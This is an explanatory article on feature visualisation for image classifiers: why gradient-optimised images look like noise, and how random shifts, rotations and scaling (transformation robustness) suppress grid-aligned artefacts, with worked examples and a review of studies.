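# Transformation robustness in feature visualisation: making recognisable images and judging whether they show real features

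## What feature visualisation is and why unconstrained images look like noise

Feature visualisation is a method for studying neural networks that process images by making a synthetic picture of what some part of a network responds to. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels a little at a time until that part responds strongly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks reach their outputs, have used the method since 2009. Without further constraints, it usually produces something close to television static. Transformation robustness is a common remedy that adds little computation. It requires the image to keep its effect on the network when it is randomly shifted, rotated and resized by small amounts. The resulting pictures often contain things people can name, such as fur or wheels, but the picture alone does not show whether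 the network relies on fur or wheels when it processes ordinary photographs.

### Units, activations and gradients

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind that most of this research has studied, each layer slides small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is called an activation, and it is high when the window matches the filter's pattern well. A filter's activations at all positions form a grid called a channel, and each cell in the grid is a neuron. For example, the classifier studied in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) has 256 channels in its fifth layer,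 each a 13 by 13 grid. A classifier's final layer has one output per class, so networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 outputs.

A "unit" is the part of the network under study. It can be a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted mixture of many channels.

The gradient of a unit's activation is a list with one entry for every number in the image, giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. The classifier that Yosinski and colleagues used takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so its gradient has about 155,000 entries. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes them all in one backward pass. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to change the image.

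### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the basic procedure its name. Write *a*(*x*) for a unit's activation on an image *x*. They looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x),$$

the image with the highest activation among all images of a fixed overall magnitude ρ. Without some such bound, extreme pixel values alone could keep pushing the activation up. The function *a* generally has many peaks and no formula gives the highest one, so they climbed it:

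1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
4. Take a small step of size ε along the gradient: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon\,\partial a/\partial x_t$.
5. Rescale the image to magnitude ρ and return to step 2, until the activation stops rising.

Later work often drops the rescaling and penalises large pixel values instead. The rest of the loop has hardly changed.

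The experimenter chooses what to maximise. Maximising a single neuron shows what drives a channel at one place in the image. Maximising the sum over a whole channel lets the pattern appear anywhere, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures this way in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article in the online journal Distill. Maximising the squared activations of an entire layer strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. Recent work often maximises activation along a chosen direction in a layer's activation space. *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions that stand for human concepts such as "horse" or "pool table".

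Class outputs call for one more decision. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The probability of "banana" rises when the banana logit rises, but it also rises when the other 999 logits fall, which is often easier to achieve. An image can therefore get a high banana probability mostly by containing no evidence for other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising logits, but they were unsure that this standard explanation was the reason, since softmax may just be harder to optimise through. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give a reason to prefer maximising the probability. Maximising the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, because the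 two antelopes look alike, so the image may lack the features that distinguish a hartebeest.

### Why the plain method gives noise

Erhan and colleagues got the loop to work with almost no constraint. They trained networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural-image patches of 12 by 12. For a given unit, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the loop no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that it had worked on the smaller images because those images were simple.

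Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the approach to convolutional image classifiers, where the problem became clear. In a typical case, Nguyen and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the image to increase the "bell pepper" output of a standard ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine coloured speckle. Yosinski and colleagues describe such images as collections of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (detail that alternates over a few pixels) and common motifs repeated without overall arrangement. *Probing the Probes* reported the same problem in 2025.

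Part of the cause is how networks shrink images as they process them. Many layers have a stride of two, meaning that they move their filters two pixels at a time instead of one. When a filter three pixels wide moves along a row with this stride, its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so pixels 3, 5 and 7 fall in two windows while 2, 4 and 6 fall in one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every window containing it. Other things being equal, every second pixel therefore gets twice the gradient of its neighbours, and on a two-dimensional image the imbalance grows to a factor of four. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in such gradients to this uneven overlap. Gradient ascent then copies the checkerboard into the image, because pixels with larger gradients change most at each step.

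They blamed a second, less orderly pattern on max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window. On the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the maximum, so the gradient has isolated spikes.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this effect. They studied attribution methods, which map the pixels of a photograph that influenced a decision, but many of these methods use the same kind of gradient as feature visualisation. In ResNet50, a widely used classifier, high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed a similar trend. This control matters most because it shows that the pattern can arise without learning. Replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly weakened the effect. Gradients with the high frequencies filtered out predicted small changes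 in the network's output almost as well as the full gradients did.

That does not explain all of the noise, and two other proposals attribute some of it to training. Yosinski and colleagues noticed that first-layer filters for coarse edges have much higher average activations than those for fine edges, 90 against 5.4 in one comparison, probably because natural images contain more energy at coarse scales. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may need larger weights on the fine-edge filters for them to have any effect, and those weights would then amplify fine detail when the gradient passes back to the image. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis and called for more study.

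Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, go further and argue that small filters bias a network towards learning fine patterns, because a filter confined to a few pixels must cover a wide band of frequencies. In one experiment they added a very faint class-specific signal to the high frequencies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Simple linear networks with small filters and three hidden layers learned to use the signal and reached 98% accuracy on test images that also carried it. Networks with filters as wide as the image reached 41%. The bias did not appear on handwritten digits, which have no useful fine detail, so it seems to need both small filters and data with useful fine detail. If this account is right, some of the "noise" in an unconstrained visualisation reflects patterns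 the network learned.

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misjudges them while people see little or no change. The method is nearly the same. If the loop starts from a photograph of a school bus and aims at a different class, a change too slight to bother a person can make the network classify it as an ostrich. A common explanation, which Yosinski and colleagues cite, is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so tiny changes to 155,000 numbers, each in the direction the gradient favours, add up to a large change in activation. This explains why so many images excite a unit strongly but look like nothing to a person. It does not explain why they are so finely patterned. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that using larger filters, or vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches without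 the usual convolutions), reduced the high-frequency bias but left the networks about as easy to fool.

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they did not fully understand why the patterns form, although strides and pooling seemed an important part of the answer. None of the later studies measures how much of the noise in a given visualisation comes from the architecture and how much from learning. This matters because removing a pattern discards evidence if the network learned it, but not if it comes only from the stride. Olah and colleagues also observed that running the optimisation for long enough tends to bring out some of what the neuron really detects, underneath the noise.

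### The range of constraints

A regulariser is any constraint or penalty that steers the optimisation loop towards some images and away from others. Usually, the program maximises *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) is the penalty and λ sets its strength. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from weak to strong. At the weak end, there is no constraint and the result is close to an adversarial example. At the strong end, the experimenter searches a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most, instead of synthesising an image.

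Frequency penalties are among the weaker forms of regularisation. They penalise total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image every few steps, as Yosinski and colleagues did. Both methods suppress noise, but they also suppress sharp edges, which may be what the unit responds to.

Transformation robustness comes next on the scale. It grew out of work at Google in 2015. That June, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported in *Inceptionism* that turning noise into a banana works poorly unless the image must also share some statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their post does not describe jitter, the random shifting of the image between steps, although it is often cited for it. Google's *DeepDream* (2015) announcement released a notebook the following month, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which lists random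 jitter among a few useful tricks and sets it to 32 pixels by default. Mike Tyka pointed out the connection between jitter and the gradient artefacts, and Odena and colleagues later showed it in a side-by-side comparison. DeepDream images had severe artefacts when the network stayed at one fixed position and milder ones when the position changed at every step, because the shifts move the checkerboard around and part of it cancels. The 2017 Distill article added random rotation and scaling to jitter and called the whole family transformation robustness. *SALVE* and *Probing the Probes* still use random transformations eight years later.

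Learned priors are stronger. A second model that has learned what photographs look like generates or scores the image, and the results can be close to photorealistic. But as Olah and colleagues point out, a viewer may be unable to tell which parts of the picture come from the studied network and which come from the second model. Other recent methods borrow statistics from real images without a full generative model. Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, hold the strength of each spatial frequency constant and optimise only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. Gorgun and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, match the distribution of real images more directly.

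Dataset examples cannot contain optimisation noise, but they can leave the cause of a response unclear. If a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, you can't tell from the image whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Synthesis can separate the cause of a response from things that merely appear with it. Dataset examples can also show too narrow a range of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine strongest training images were mostly dog faces and included no flowers, yet it responded to flowers on a blanket, and the optimised images partly showed this.

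Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the trade-off into one formula. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of *x* among natural images. They propose drawing pictures from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}.$$

At β = 0 this gives ordinary photographs unrelated to the unit, and as β grows, the unit's activation gets more weight relative to naturalness. In this view, a regulariser is a stand-in for *p*(*x*), an assumption about what images look like, and the finished picture reflects both that assumption and what activates the unit.

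### A natural look and a genuine feature

Whether a visualisation looks natural enough for a person to recognise something in it is a separate question from whether it shows a genuine feature, meaning a pattern that causes the unit's response when the network processes natural images. Zhou and colleagues give some evidence that strong activation does not guarantee a recognisable picture. They tuned several methods, including their own, to similar activation levels on 100 features. On a four-point clarity scale, human raters gave Zhou and colleagues' method an average of 2.92 and Fel and colleagues' method an average of 1.92.

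One channel in the fifth layer of the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied is an example of a genuine feature. It responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, even though ImageNet has no class for faces. By changing the scene in front of a live camera and watching the activation, they found that the channel kept responding when scale, pose and lighting changed.

An artefact is a pattern in a visualisation that comes from the method or the architecture and plays no part in how the network responds to natural images. The standard example is the checkerboard pattern caused by uneven strides.

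Many pictures are harder to classify as real features or artefacts. When Mordvintsev and colleagues visualised the "dumbbell" class of one network, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm. If arms in real photographs raise the network's dumbbell score, they are a genuine feature, and the visualisation has correctly exposed the network's mistake. In contrast, the signal that Ortega Caro and colleagues planted drove the classifications of their small-filter networks, but a person looking at the images would not have seen it. A constraint that pulls pictures towards ordinary photographs would tend to hide such a pattern, a limitation Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

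## How random transformations suppress noise

Transformation robustness changes the objective but leaves most of the optimisation loop the same. The program maximises the unit's average activation over many slightly moved copies of the image, rather than its activation on one fixed image, so a pattern that activates the unit only in one exact position adds little to the average.

### The averaged objective

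Let *T* be a random transformation, for example a shift of a few pixels followed by a small rotation. The experimenter decides in advance how far *T* may move the image. The goal is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x F(x), \qquad F(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[a(T(x))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over all the transformations, weighted by their probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote jitter in this form, with every shift up to a maximum equally likely. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, stated it for any random transformation, including one that renders a three-dimensional object from a random viewpoint. They wanted adversarial examples that would still fool a classifier after printing, but the averaging works in the same way.

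An image can have a high average activation without producing a high activation under every transformation. For example, an image that produces an activation of 30 under half of the transformations and 0 under the other half averages 15, which is higher than the average for an image that produces 14 under all of them.

Computing *F* exactly is expensive. With 17 possible horizontal shifts and 17 vertical ones, each step would need 289 passes through the network, before any rotation. Fortunately, one random draw per step is enough. Suppose that transformation $T_i$ has probability $p_i$. Each pixel of the moved copy is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, plus a constant where the program has to fill in an empty border, so $T_i(x) = M_i x + b_i$ for some matrix $M_i$. The chain rule gives

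$$\nabla F(x) = \sum_i p_i\, M_i^{\top}\, \nabla a(M_i x + b_i).$$

The factor $M_i^{\top}$ carries the gradient back through the transformation. If $T_i$ moved the image three pixels to the right, $M_i^{\top}$ moves the gradient three pixels to the left, so that each entry lands on the pixel it belongs to. Instead of computing the whole sum, the program can draw a single $T_i$ with probability $p_i$ and compute the gradient for that transformation alone. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the whole sum on average, although any one draw may be far off. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that exchanging the gradient and the average in this way requires a source of randomness that does not depend on the quantity the program is optimising. That condition holds here because the experimenter fixes the probabilities before the loop starts.

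In pseudocode, the loop is:

```
x ← random noise
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    draw a random transformation T
    y ← T(x)                           (a moved copy)
    g ← gradient of a at y             (one backward pass)
    h ← g carried back through T
    x ← x + ε · h
return x
```

The program discards the moved copy after each step without moving *x* itself. Because each step is small, the image accumulates contributions from many draws, which are averaged over the run. An experimenter can also average several draws within a step, as Athalye and colleagues did with 40 at a time for three-dimensional objects.

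Many programs rescale each gradient to a standard length before taking the step. The guarantee above then holds only approximately, because a draw with a weak gradient counts as much as a draw with a strong one.

### A worked example: one linear detector

A simple example with a single row of pixels illustrates how the averaging affects coarse and fine patterns. A detector at a fixed position computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = \sum_n w_n x_n$. Jitter shifts the row by a whole number of pixels from −*k* to *k*, with all 2*k* + 1 shifts equally likely.

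Because the detector is linear, its average response to the shifted rows equals its response to the average of the shifted rows. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) gives the general rule for that average: it is the original image convolved with the distribution of shifts, which means smeared out in proportion to how likely each shift is. With equally likely shifts, every pixel becomes the mean of the 2*k* + 1 pixels around it. Such a moving average leaves the shape of a regular wave unchanged and multiplies its strength by

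$$H_k(\omega) = \frac{\sin\!\big((2k+1)\,\omega/2\big)}{(2k+1)\,\sin(\omega/2)},$$

a standard formula in signal processing that appears, for instance, in DSPRelated's *Running Sum Lowpass Filter*. Here ω is the wave's angular frequency, 2π divided by the number of pixels after which it repeats.

The finest possible stripes repeat every two pixels, one light and one dark. With *k* = 1, the possible shifts are −1, 0 and 1 pixels. The zero shift leaves the stripes unchanged and the other two swap light and dark, so the average is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 of the original. With *k* = 8, nine of the 17 shifts are even and eight are odd, so the average is 1/17 of the original. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels hardly changes under a one-pixel shift, and it keeps about 99% of its strength at *k* = 1 and 60% at *k* = 8.

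| Wave repeats every | Factor at *k* = 1 | Factor at *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | −0.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 16 pixels | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| 32 pixels | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 64 pixels | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The same factors multiply the gradient, so they set how fast the loop adds each wave to the image. With *k* = 8, the loop adds the finest stripes at one-seventeenth of the rate without jitter. A negative factor means the loop adds the wave with light and dark reversed. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply together, so the factor for a checkerboard is 1/9 at *k* = 1 and 1/289 at *k* = 8.

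Even in this simple case, jitter is a crude filter. DSPGuide's *Moving Average Filters* notes that a moving average cannot cleanly separate one band of frequencies from another. At *k* = 8, a wave that repeats every 11.3 pixels keeps about 21% of its strength, with its peaks and troughs swapped. The coarser 16-pixel wave keeps less.

The factors also assume an average over every possible draw, but a real run has a limited number of draws. Each draw multiplies the finest stripes by either +1 or −1, so after *n* steps the average multiplier typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√*n*. That is 0.02 after 2,560 steps, the length of a run in *Feature Visualization*, but 0.22 after 20. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), high-frequency patterns from the strides remained after runs of 20 steps with random shifts, random scaling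 and blurring. Too few draws may be part of the reason, though the researchers did not test this.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over random changes to the input damps them. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the network's output rises and falls as a single pixel gets brighter or darker, not how fine the detail in a picture is. The theorem helps to explain why averaged gradients are less erratic, but it does not directly apply to stripes, even though it resembles a general version of the example.

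### What jitter removes from a channel

The linear detector sits at one position, so it is a fair model for maximising a single neuron. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) optimised images for the neuron at the centre of each channel and found that strong jitter made high activations hard to reach reliably. It kept jitter of 16 pixels in the later layers, reduced it to 4 in some middle ones and removed it in the earliest blocks studied, which made the images less interpretable but the activation values more accurate. We would expect this from the linear model, since neurons in early layers respond to small patterns, and a large shift moves a small pattern out of view.

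However, most visualisations maximise a whole channel, and for these the linear model gives the wrong answer. A channel applies the same detector everywhere, so when the picture moves, the activations move with it and their sum stays the same, apart from effects at the edges. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove this for any convolutional network that never skips positions. In such a network, averaging the objective over shifts would leave it unchanged, so jitter would not remove any pattern, however fine.

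Jitter has an effect because real networks skip positions. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. A max-pooling layer with a stride of two keeps the larger value in each successive pair, so it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A unit that adds up these outputs would respond with 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, even though a person would see the same stripes.

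Plain gradient ascent can exploit that difference by placing the stripes so that they straddle the pairs. With jitter over both alignments, the average response is 3 wherever the stripes start, so aligning them with the grid no longer helps. But the stripes still produce that response of 3, so jitter doesn't remove the reward for making stripes.

The grid spacing increases with depth because strides multiply. Zhang compared responses to shifted images throughout VGG, a classifier with five pooling layers. Before the first pooling layer, the activations shifted exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled the required multiple. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes the same behaviour for a combined stride of four, where moving the input by four pixels moves the output by one and,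 apart from edge effects, only four different versions of the output can occur. According to the layer table in Mahendran and Vedaldi, neighbouring activations in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, are 16 input pixels apart. By the end of InceptionResNetV2 the spacing is 60 pixels, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact agreement for only one shift in 3,600.

Jittering the image over one full stride therefore replaces the network, in effect, with a version that skips no positions. Each random shift places the image differently on the network's grid, and together the shifts cover every placement. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly describe jitter as a way to counteract the heavy downsampling in early layers.

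The same effect appears in the gradient. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in the ResNet family, a filter one pixel wide with a stride of two. The filter reads the same one position in every four, and the other three receive no gradient through it. Along a single row that it reads, the even positions get all the gradient. With jitter of one pixel either way, the even positions get a third of the gradient and the odd ones two-thirds. With jitter of eight pixels, the shares are 9/17 and 8/17. Subtracting the odd share from the even share gives −1/3 and 1/17, the same factors as before, now applied to the checkerboard in the gradient.

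Jitter mainly removes patterns that depend on a particular alignment with the pixel grid. This is useful because it is unclear how much of the noise comes from the architecture and how much from what the network learned. Textures in photographs appear at every offset from the grid, so a channel that has learned to respond to a fine texture should still respond reasonably well under jitter, while its response to a checkerboard that works at only one alignment should weaken. The separation is imperfect because a network can also respond more strongly to a real texture at some offsets than at others.

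### Rotation, scaling and resampling

A shift moves every point by the same distance, while rotation and scaling about the centre move each point in proportion to its distance from the centre. At 100 pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 8.7 pixels and a scaling of 5% moves it 5 pixels. At 10 pixels, the same transformations move it 0.87 and 0.5 pixels.

Azulay and Weiss treat smooth transformations of this kind as a different small shift in each part of the picture. A shift by exactly one stride does not reduce a channel's activation, but no small rotation moves every part of the picture by a whole number of strides. A pattern that must line up with the grid in many places at once will therefore be out of place in most of them.

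Rotation and scaling also disturb the spacing between parts, which shifts preserve. Suppose a detector with a wide view depends on fine stripes staying aligned across its whole field. After a 5% enlargement, stripes that repeat every two pixels are half a cycle out only 20 pixels from the centre, so light falls where dark should be. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels would be half a cycle out at 320 pixels, beyond the border of a typical 224-pixel input. These transformations therefore disrupt the long-range alignment of fine detail first. Local detail changes much less, since a 5% change in spacing is hardly noticeable within a filter three pixels wide.

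A vision model that tolerates shifts does not necessarily tolerate rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) transformed photographs, extracted features with DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, moved the features back into place and used them to label the regions of the picture. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 for untouched photographs and 0.760 after a shift in which pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. It fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn. Feature visualisation commonly uses rotations of only a few degrees, so this result does not show how large the drop would be there.

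Rotation and scaling also blur the image slightly, which whole-pixel jitter does not. After a small rotation, most points of the new grid fall between the old pixels, so the program has to estimate their values. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Along one row, a point a quarter of the way between two pixels gets 3/4 of one and 1/4 of the other, which halves the contrast of stripes one pixel wide. A point midway gets equal parts of light and dark, and the stripes vanish. A wave 32 pixels long keeps more than 99% of its contrast in both cases.

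Resampling blurs an image regardless of whether its patterns tolerate movement. If a program shifts a row of pixels by half a pixel, to the left or right at random, the average result is the row smoothed with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. Zhang uses this filter, among others, to blur a network's activations before the network skips positions. Unlike whole-pixel jitter, resampling weakens fine detail in every random draw, so it affects a channel measured across all positions as much as a neuron at a fixed position.

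Part of the benefit that people credit to transformation robustness therefore comes from smoothing. An experimenter could estimate how much by comparing images made with rotation that blends neighbouring pixels to images made with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies pixels without mixing them.

The closest thing to a separate trial of each transformation comes from a brain imaging study, *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022). The researchers applied shifts, rotation and resizing one at a time to the same channel. All three left artefacts at the image borders. Shifts seemed to make the pattern denser, and resizing tended to make it sharper, which smoothing alone would not do. But the researchers applied each transformation only at every fiftieth of 256 steps, or about five times in all. Five draws are far too few to approximate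 an average, so the trial is better evidence of side effects than of how the method performs at full strength.

### Comparison with blurring and total variation

Another way to suppress noise is to penalise fine detail directly, through total variation or blurring. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 99 for a row of 100 pixels that alternate between 0 and 1, but only 1 for a row with a single edge from 0 to 1, so it penalises noise much more than outlines.

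The penalty's effect on outlines depends on its formula. If it adds up plain differences between neighbouring pixels, an edge of height 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it rises in one jump or in four steps of a quarter. If it adds up squared differences, the jump still adds 1, but the four steps add only 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so blurring the edge lowers the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both. Plain differences left isolated spikes in their images, so they chose squares, which removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

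Blurring the image during the run softens edges more than random transformations do. A blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turns the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. Repeated blurring widens the edge further unless the gradient updates keep restoring it. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring at every step as equivalent to penalising the squared strength of each wave, more heavily at higher frequencies.

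These penalties all suppress fine detail, whether or not it helps the network to recognise anything. Whole-pixel jitter suppresses patterns that depend on their exact position. A channel that detects edges can still detect a sharp edge after it moves, so jitter does not penalise its sharpness. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that jitter often gave crisp, high-resolution images, which fits this account. Jitter did not fix unnatural colours or stop fragments from repeating without forming a sensible whole. Neither problem depends on the pixel grid, so there is no reason to expect jitter to fix it.

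Researchers disagree about which constraint matters most. According to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, Mahendran and Vedaldi considered total variation the most important part of their method. In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019) found that jitter had the most pronounced effect when they visualised networks that outline tumours in brain scans. They varied one constraint at a time, with jitter from 0 to 20 pixels and total variation over a ten-thousandfold range of strengths. They found that two or three pixels of jitter were enough to reduce the noise and bring out shapes. Total variation made the images smoother and removed isolated specks.

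Both groups judged the pictures by eye, on different networks and different kinds of images, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. But the tumour networks' sensitivity to a few pixels fits the idea that jitter breaks up alignment with a grid, since a one-pixel shift is enough to spoil the finest alignments.

### Why the surviving patterns might be recognisable

Noise suppression does not explain why the pictures should contain fur or wheels, since removing noise could just as well leave a smooth, meaningless pattern. Natekar and colleagues, for example, produced images with distinct shapes but could not tell whether the shapes reflected what the filters detect.

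The usual explanation is that training makes a network respond more steadily to patterns found in photographs than to other patterns. Objects appear in photographs at many positions, sizes and angles, and most training procedures add variety by cropping each photograph at random. To classify such images well, a network has to respond to a wheel wherever it appears. Training creates no comparable need for steady responses to patterns that never occur in photographs. If this is right, requiring a steady response under random transformations favours the kinds of pattern found in the training photographs, which people recognise.

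Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, where a network gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partial invariance, where it does so only for patterns like those in its training set. They shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. Three standard classifiers changed their top answer for 6% to 7% of them when the photographs were cropped as in training, and for 18% to 20% when they were shrunk and placed on a black background. Azulay and Weiss conclude that training teaches networks to tolerate shifts mainly in images very similar to the training images.

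The comparison is imperfect because a one-pixel shift is larger relative to a shrunken object. Other versions of two of the networks showed an effect in the same direction, with rates of 5% to 14% for the crops and 11% to 29% on black. So even with familiar-looking images, the networks are far from fully tolerant of small shifts.

Fel and colleagues note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that high-frequency patterns appear less often when the network is adversarially robust, meaning that small image changes designed to fool it rarely alter its answer. This links the noise to fragile responses, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

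Azulay and Weiss show that networks respond more steadily to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones. But the explanation also needs the converse, that an image with a steady response must be familiar, and this does not follow. An optimiser searches a vast number of images and has to find only one exception. Athalye and colleagues showed that such exceptions exist by using the same averaging to make adversarial examples that survive transformation.

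A simpler possibility is that the gradient always contains coarse structure but noise hides it, in which case training on varied photographs plays no special part. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune credit blurring with helping the optimiser find solutions with more overall structure, and random transformations might do the same. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) suggest something similar in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, where they optimised the compressed representation used by an image generator and compared four strengths of each constraint. Mild transformations improved the pictures. For one feature, stronger transformations together with a penalty on unusual values turned a muddy texture into a clear cable-like shape, matching the real images that activate the feature. They take this as a sign that the constraints help the optimiser escape uninterpretable solutions, but the example does not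 show which constraint was responsible because both changed together.

There is little direct evidence about recognition. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people which of two pictures had content that was easier to understand, and people preferred at least some regularisation at every layer tested. However, the pictures were reconstructions of photographs from a network's activations, and the comparison varied the overall weight of the penalties on pixel values and differences, not the amount of jitter. To show the effect of jitter, they compare two "tree frog" images, and the one made with jitter has larger and crisper structures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also judged their results by eye, and note that the field still has no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is.

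## Choosing the transformations and their strength

An experimenter has to choose which transformations to apply to the image and how large each can be. If the range is too narrow, noise stays in the image, but if it is too wide, the image can lose what the unit distinguishes, such as the direction of an edge. Experimenters often start with the values that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017.

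### The 2017 recipe

At every step, the recipe in *Feature Visualization* puts the image through six operations in a fixed order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The padding is there to avoid artefacts at the borders. When an image shifts to the right, an empty strip opens on the left. If the program fills the strip with black, the copy contains a long straight edge that has nothing to do with the unit, and the optimiser may exploit it. Padding puts a neutral border there instead. Pixels near the border still develop more slowly than the rest because, with shifts of up to 16 pixels either way, the outermost column stays in view in only 17 of 33 draws. A simple precaution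 is to make the image slightly larger than necessary and trim it at the end.

The first shift breaks the alignment between fine patterns and the network's grid, while scaling and rotation also disturb the spacing between a pattern's parts. The article does not explain the second shift, but the linear detector from the previous section suggests one benefit. For a detector at a fixed position, a single random shift of up to 16 pixels reduces a wave that repeats every 22 pixels to 21% of its strength and swaps its light and dark parts. Adding the second shift reduces the strength to about 6%, because two random shifts produce moderate displacements more often than extreme ones and so smooth the wave more evenly.

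The program repeats the six operations for 2,560 steps, so each of the 55 combinations of scale and angle comes up about 47 times. It updates the image with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam changes each number according to a running average of its gradients, which covers roughly the last ten steps with the usual settings. If a pattern's gradient changes sign from one draw to the next, the contributions largely cancel in that average and the pattern grows slowly. The recipe also represents the image as a sum of waves instead of as pixels, which is a separate way of reducing noise.

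### The same channel with and without transformations

Lucid, the code library released by Olah and colleagues, includes a notebook that reproduces the article's comparison on InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The notebook optimises a 64-pixel image for channel 452 of a middle layer and saves it after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. When plain pixels are optimised without transformations, high-frequency patterns dominate the image, and *Feature Visualization* notes that tuning the learning rate does not remove them. Even small random transformations suppress this noise.

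However, the two demonstrations that show this differ in more than their transformations. The run without transformations optimises pixels, while the run with them uses the library's default, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Some of the visible improvement therefore comes from the change in how the image is described. The last part of the notebook has a separate switch for each, so an experimenter can change the transformations alone.

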